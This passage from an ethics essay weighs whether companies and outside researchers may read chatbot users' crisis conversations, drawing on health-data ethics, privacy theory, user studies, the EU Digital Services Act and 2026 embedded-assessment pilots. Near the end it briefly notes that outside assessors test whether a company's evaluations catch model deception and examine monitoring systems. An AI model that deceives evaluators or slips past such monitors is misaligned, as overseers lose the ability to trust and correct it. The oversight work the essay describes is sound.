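The most developed argument for access concerns medical records. *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society* (Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian, 2016) starts from Peter Singer's example of someone who walks past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. That person ought to wade in, even if it muddies their clothes. The paper uses the example to support a broad version of the duty of easy rescue, under which people ought to do anything that burdens them little and greatly benefits someone else. The duty also has a collective form, for cases where many small contributions add up. If everyone could together end a blood shortage by posting a few millilitres of blood each, each person ought to send some.

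On this view, the woman in the example ought to let researchers study her late-night conversation if the risk to her is minimal, because what they learn might stop the chatbot from giving another suicidal user a dangerous answer.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues also think consent protects patients less than it seems to. A hospital keeps a patient's record whether or not she agrees to research, so her refusal does not protect it from theft. Asking for consent also distorts the results. In the reviews they cite, only about half of patients consented, and those who refused differed from the rest in ways that researchers could not predict. When the Hamburg Cancer Registry had to start asking for consent, registrations fell by 70% and research on the registry ended.

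One argument that the risk is small rests on an estimate that breaches at health care providers expose the records of about 0.02% of Americans a year, compared with a 0.7% chance of injury on the roads. The estimate leaves out data-management companies, which lost most of the breached records. Including them raises the rate to about 0.3%. The stated reasons for excluding them are that they do not carry out health research and that the breaches would have happened anyway. But a chatbot company that studies its own users is both the data company and the researcher, so the higher figure may be the better guide.

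Even so, Porsdam Mann and colleagues would probably not support routine access to crisis conversations. They warn that a leak from a mental health study is more likely to cause harm, and they say research on suicide attempts, for example, might exceed minimal risk. For riskier studies they want consent, unless getting it is impracticable and the benefits very significantly outweigh the likely harm. They would also tell the public about such research and compensate anyone it harmed. A secure facility from which researchers cannot remove data might reduce the risk to minimal.

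The main objection, made in *In Defence of informed consent for health record research* (Ploug, 2020), is that this is not a duty of rescue. Rescue means preventing harm, while the definition above mentions only costs and benefits. Under that definition, a passer-by would have to buy an inflatable unicorn for a child happily bathing in the pond, provided the toy was cheap and the child would love it. Research also prevents harm much less reliably than pulling a drowning child from a pond does. A study may find nothing new, or its findings may go unused, as OpenAI's did for months after its study with MIT.

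Ploug concludes that people have at most an imperfect duty to take part in research, meaning that they must help others but can choose how. The woman could fulfil it by donating her chat log or by giving blood.

A defender of access could reply that chatbot safety is closer to rescue than most medical research is. A drug can take more than a decade to reach patients, but a company can change its model within weeks, and more suicidal users will write to it in the meantime. This is a good reply for studies that lead directly to a fix, but it doesn't address how unevenly the burdens are distributed. The collective duty applies only if the burden on *each* person is small, and the average can be small even when a few people risk a great deal, such as a user who is hiding her plans from a violent partner. Researchers cannot identify these people if they never ask users for permission.

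### Learning health systems and untested practice

A second argument for access concerns institutions more than individuals. A learning health system continuously studies its own routine care to improve it. In 2013, the bioethicists Ruth Faden, Nancy Kass and colleagues proposed an ethics for such systems. *Accommodating quality and service improvement research within existing ethical principles* summarizes their framework as seven obligations: to respect patients' rights and dignity, respect clinicians' judgments, give each patient optimal care, avoid imposing non-clinical risks and burdens, address health inequalities, keep learning, and contribute to the common purpose of improving care.

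According to *What makes public health studies ethical?*, Faden and colleagues hold that patients have an obligation, under limited conditions, to contribute to learning that is part of their own care. Patients benefit from what doctors learned by treating earlier patients, so it seems fair that they contribute too. Kass and Faden also argue that research ethics has relied too heavily on informed consent as the way to respect patients. According to *Genomic testing in healthcare*, they would also have the health system involve patients in decisions about what it studies, be open about those studies, and be accountable for whether the lessons are put into practice.

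The framework does not transfer easily to chatbots, because most of its obligations fall on the institution. An ordinary ChatGPT user has no clinician, no promise of optimal care and no HIPAA protection. A company that expects its users to contribute, without accepting the duties a hospital has towards its patients, is applying only part of the framework. It would have a better claim on its users' help if it accepted more of those duties, for instance by publishing what it learned from crisis conversations and what it changed as a result, though even that might not justify skipping ethics review. *What makes public health studies ethical?* supports much of the framework but rejects calls to exempt such work from review.

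Michelle Meyer's defense of Facebook's emotional contagion study also supports access, because a company that never tests its answers to suicidal users is experimenting on them too. Meyer calls the failure to notice this the "A/B illusion". In 16 studies with 5,873 participants, published in 2019, Meyer and colleagues found that people often objected to a randomized comparison of two policies even when they would have accepted either one for everyone without a test.

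In medicine, too, refusing to study care does not make it safe. *Towards a national genomics medicine service* points out that ordinary care also harms patients, through unproven traditional practices and biased judgment, and exposes them to privacy risks that bring no clinical benefit.

Critics can accept all of this and still reject routine access. Meyer's point justifies finding out whether a chatbot's answers work, but a company can learn a lot about that from simulated users, volunteers and automatic counts. The point supports reading real conversations only after the company has learned what it can from those methods.

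### Access as a wrong without harm

Suppose a contractor reads the woman's conversation, never works out who she is and soon forgets it. Many people would still feel that the contractor, or the company, had wronged her. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why. For Nissenbaum, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, not that it stays secret. Those norms depend on whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. A nurse who tells a doctor about a patient's suicidal thoughts follows the norms of a clinic, but would break them by telling the patient's employer.

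When a contractor scores the woman's chat to improve a product, the chat has gone to a new recipient under new terms. This counts against the company even if nothing leaks.

People have been confiding in general-purpose chatbots for only a few years, so there are few settled norms about who may read these conversations. A user might think of ChatGPT as a diary, a therapist, a search engine or a company's help desk, and each comparison implies a different answer. Under Nissenbaum's theory, a flow of information that breaks existing expectations is presumptively wrong, but it can be justified if whoever wants access shows that it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old practice did. If people come to a chatbot for help, there is a reasonable case for letting researchers study whether it helps them. The case is much weaker for using their conversations to build customer service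 software, as Crisis Text Line allowed with its own users' messages.

The charge of exploitation concerns a company's power over users in crisis, some of whom have nobody else to tell. A company that gains from their position may be taking unfair advantage of it. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that a deal can be exploitative even when both sides agree to it and gain. For example, a driver stranded in a snowstorm may gladly pay ten times the usual price for a tow. Similarly, a user in crisis may benefit from a reply at two in the morning while the company gains a record that it can use for years.

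Wertheimer also saw the problem with the charge of exploitation. A company that turned suicidal users away would exploit nobody but would leave them worse off, and it seems odd to judge a company that helps them more harshly than one that refuses. The best answer is that a company could give a user exactly the same reply and leave her conversation out of research until she agreed, and it would lose little by doing so. ChatGPT lets users opt out of training, which weakens the charge, but only for users who find the option.

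Both complaints are more serious when a company can profit from the research, because findings meant to protect users can also show the company how to keep them. Moore and colleagues found that conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message. A growth team could use that finding to prolong conversations, even if a safety team treated it as a warning. OpenAI has a growing reason to care how long people stay, since it announced this summer that advertisers would be able to place ads in ChatGPT across Europe.

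Profit alone does not make research wrong. Hospitals and drug companies earn money from research, and a safer chatbot is worth having even if it also sells better. A company could address most of the concern about profit by promising not to use findings from crisis conversations for advertising or to increase use of its products, and by letting an outsider check that it kept the promise.

### What people expect, and what they do when someone is watching

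Both sides make claims about users that researchers can test. Arguments from contextual integrity depend on what users expect, and the claim that access does little harm depends partly on whether it makes people confide less.

Many users seem to expect more protection than they have. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. The team left the word "privacy" out of its recruitment materials to avoid attracting people who were especially worried about it. Participants wrongly believed that rules like HIPAA covered their chats, and they took the chatbot's apparent empathy as a sign that someone would be accountable. They also tended to regard emotional disclosures as less sensitive than financial details or their location.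 The sample is too small to show how common these mistakes are.

People do not readily accept research on what they write, even when it is public. In a 2018 survey of 268 Twitter users by Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes, most respondents did not know that researchers studied public tweets, and most thought researchers should ask permission first. Their answers varied with the topic and with who was doing the study, much as Nissenbaum's theory would predict. They would presumably worry more about research on their private messages about suicide.

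A company can easily change how protected people feel. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, asked 768 college students to imagine a university chatbot. Half read a version with a statement that it would collect little personal information and protect what they shared. They rated their privacy as much better protected than the others did, by about nine-tenths of a standard deviation. This suggests that such a statement reassures people whether or not it is true, although the experiment measured only impressions and stated intentions, and nobody in it confided anything.

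The evidence on behavior is older and less direct. In a 2014 experiment at the University of Southern California, Gale Lucas and colleagues had 239 adults talk to an animated on-screen interviewer, telling some that software alone controlled it and others that a person did. Those who thought they were talking only to software reported less fear of disclosing things and showed sadness more openly. This is the closest test of the question, because it changed only what people believed about a human observer. However, it tested the effect of a live listener, and someone who might read the log months later may have a weaker effect.

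Awareness of surveillance can also change what people do online. In 2016 the legal scholar Jonathon Penney reported that views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell sharply after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. The comparison with research on AI conversations is imperfect, because those readers feared the government rather than researchers and were looking up information rather than confiding.

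In the studies that Ploug cites, between 68% and 82% of people were concerned about the privacy of their health records or the exchange of their health information, but only 12% to 15% of patients said such concerns had led them to withhold information from health staff. Most worried people evidently talk to their doctor anyway. Still, if 12% of the 1.2 million people a week in OpenAI's 2025 estimate held back, about 144,000 people would be leaving out information needed to help them, and researchers would be studying incomplete conversations.

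No published study seems to have measured whether suicidal people tell a chatbot less once they learn that researchers may read the chat. Without that evidence, nobody can say confidently that routine access is harmless or that it makes people hold back, but the uncertainty does not justify not telling users about it.

### Access under conditions

People who favor controlled access would let researchers in for a particular purpose and then shut the door again. Their usual conditions, applied to crisis conversations, are these:

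- The researchers state a question before they see any data. "How often does the chatbot stop suggesting help after a refusal?" is a question, while "What do suicidal users talk about?" is permission to browse.
- They try the least intrusive method first. Porsdam Mann and colleagues would have reviewers ask whether public or existing data could answer the question before anyone opens sensitive records.
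- People who do not depend on the company review the plan and can refuse it.
- The data stay in a secure setting. In a pilot run by the US Food and Drug Administration, the agency's operations center sent its questions to the organizations that held health records, which did the analysis themselves and returned summary counts whenever possible.
- People who have been through a crisis sit on the reviewing board and have a vote.
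- The researchers publish what they find, including results that embarrass the company.

The condition about lived experience matters because a board of engineers and psychiatrists might well assume that the most severely ill users would most want a chatbot to escalate a crisis. Varadarajan and colleagues found the opposite in their survey.

Companies already meet some of these conditions for their business customers. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a log that shows an organization when Anthropic staff have viewed its content, which they may do only for reasons on a published list. A similar log for individuals would let the woman see whether anyone had read her conversation, and why. An unexpected message about the worst night of her life could hurt her, so the log could be kept in her settings for her to open if she chose.

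The closest working example for outside research is the 2026 pilot in which Anthropic gave Stanford, Oxford and METR summaries of Claude conversations. The partners' agreements limited Anthropic's review to users' privacy, confidential information, material that could help people break its rules, and accuracy, so it could not suppress a finding because it was inconvenient. Anthropic altered or withheld less than 5% of the categories in each study, told the researchers why, and published the data they had received.

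But Anthropic chose the partners from groups it already knew, and its own staff made the final decision about which data to share. None of the three studies was about people in crisis. The Oxford team came closest by studying how people feel while they use Claude. The team found that users were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, but this does not show that the warmth caused their mood.

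Supporters of wider access object that meeting conditions takes time, and that people may die in the meantime. Anthropic found its pilot slow and expensive to run. Porsdam Mann and colleagues add that ethics committees often refuse to use the flexibility they already have, because of a "culture of caution" and worries about liability. The sensible response is to make the review stricter for more intrusive requests. A board could give standing approval to automatic counts, decide within a day or two on urgent requests to read a few conversations, and deliberate longest over releasing transcripts.

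Opponents of routine access object that a well-run review board can make it look legitimate when users never agreed to it. Ploug doubts that ethics committees can adequately protect each person's values and interests, since people differ in what they would mind. A board can partly answer this objection by requiring a prominent notice and an easy way to opt out, but it cannot know whether a particular woman would have wanted what she wrote about her brother kept out of the research.

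### Whether outsiders can see conversations now

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both began placing outside assessors inside their companies. These assessors mostly study the models, so their presence does not by itself provide the independent check that controlled access requires.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one such arrangement, meant to assess whether OpenAI's tests catch behavior such as deception. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff may use a handful of models, read their raw reasoning, and examine selected alignment tests, safety documents and transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. The announcement does not list users' conversations among these materials, though some training transcripts might derive from them. Transluce can request more access and will publicly report what OpenAI refused. OpenAI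 can ask Transluce to redact non-public information.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the pilot with Altman's earlier statement that outside researchers would get "employee level" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names three other organizations, Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire, which will look at alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. If monitoring includes the software that flags suicidal users, an assessor would have to see some real conversations to find out what the software misses.

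METR has broader access at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this access "employee-like" and says its purpose is to assess the risks of the company's models. Some employees can read flagged conversations, so this access could in principle include them, but it is unclear whether it does. A company might have good reason to exclude them, because a suicidal user might not want an expert on deceptive models to read their conversations.

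European law may eventually open another route to access. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT became a "very large online search engine" under the act on August 31, 2026. By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the serious risks its service creates, including risks to users' mental well-being.

The designation also makes Article 40 of the act apply, which gives researchers two rights to data. One covers data that is publicly accessible on the service, which excludes private chats. The other lets vetted researchers request non-public data to study those risks and judge whether the company is dealing with them. To qualify, researchers must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure and that the request is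 proportionate, and publish their results free of charge. A national regulator decides on each request. These rules are similar to the conditions above, but they do not require a board that includes people with experience of crisis.

It is not settled whether the right extends to conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has about 159 million users in the EU, and that much of what people do with ChatGPT involves no web search. The Commission's designation of Snapchat covered the social network but not private messaging. But OpenAI must also assess "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that the chat function is one of them. Even if it is, the GDPR's limits on health data would still apply. A regulator would find it much easier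 to approve a request for totals, such as how often ChatGPT suggested a helpline, than one for transcripts.

### Three uses of one conversation

A proportionality test is a way of deciding whether an intrusion is justified. Courts use versions of it when a government limits someone's rights. An intrusion passes if the aim is important enough, the measure would serve that aim, nothing less intrusive would work as well, and the benefit is worth what the person loses. The table applies the test to the woman's conversation, assuming in each case that the aim is to make the chatbot safer.

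| Use | What it could achieve | Less intrusive alternative | What it costs her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software counts the conversation | An estimate of how often crises occur and how often the chatbot suggests help | None that covers all users | A program infers that she is suicidal |
| An employee reads the full chat | An understanding of why a reply failed, and a check on the software | Reading only the messages around the reply, or chats from people who agreed | A stranger learns what she told nobody else |
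| Outside researchers receive it | A check on the company by people it does not employ | Summaries, or a visit to a secure room | More readers, and possibly another copy |

Automatic counting is acceptable if the company discards the conclusion about each user after adding it to a total and publishes no figures for small groups. Requiring consent would distort the estimate, and the counting does users little harm. The company should still tell users that it does this. Using the same software to save a label such as "suicidal" to a user's account would be far more intrusive and would need a separate justification.

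An employee's reading of conversations can be justified, but only for a question that software and volunteers cannot answer. The number of people exposed depends on that question. If 1.2 million users a week showed signs of suicidal planning, and a company checking a fix read one conversation from each of 230 of them, chosen at random, each user's chance of being picked that week would be about one in 5,200. Under routine access, users cannot know their chance. The employee would also seldom need the full chat. To judge whether the chatbot should have suggested that a user call her brother, the employee needs the messages from that night, not the job application from March.

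Sending a user's transcript to outside researchers is usually unjustified unless she agrees. Independent review is important because a company has reasons to grade its own replies generously, and outsiders may ask questions it would rather avoid. But researchers can often work independently from summaries, or by running their own analysis on the company's machines. If they must read her words, the company can first ask her permission some weeks after the conversation. An editor can then remove her town and employer, and the researchers can read the transcript in a secure room.

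Access is harder to judge when outsiders suspect a company of hiding serious failures. Asking users for consent could then defeat the purpose, because those the chatbot harmed most may be the least likely to reply. An independent board could reasonably let a few researchers read a random sample of conversations in a secure room without users' consent. The board should choose the researchers, because a company under suspicion should not pick its own investigators.
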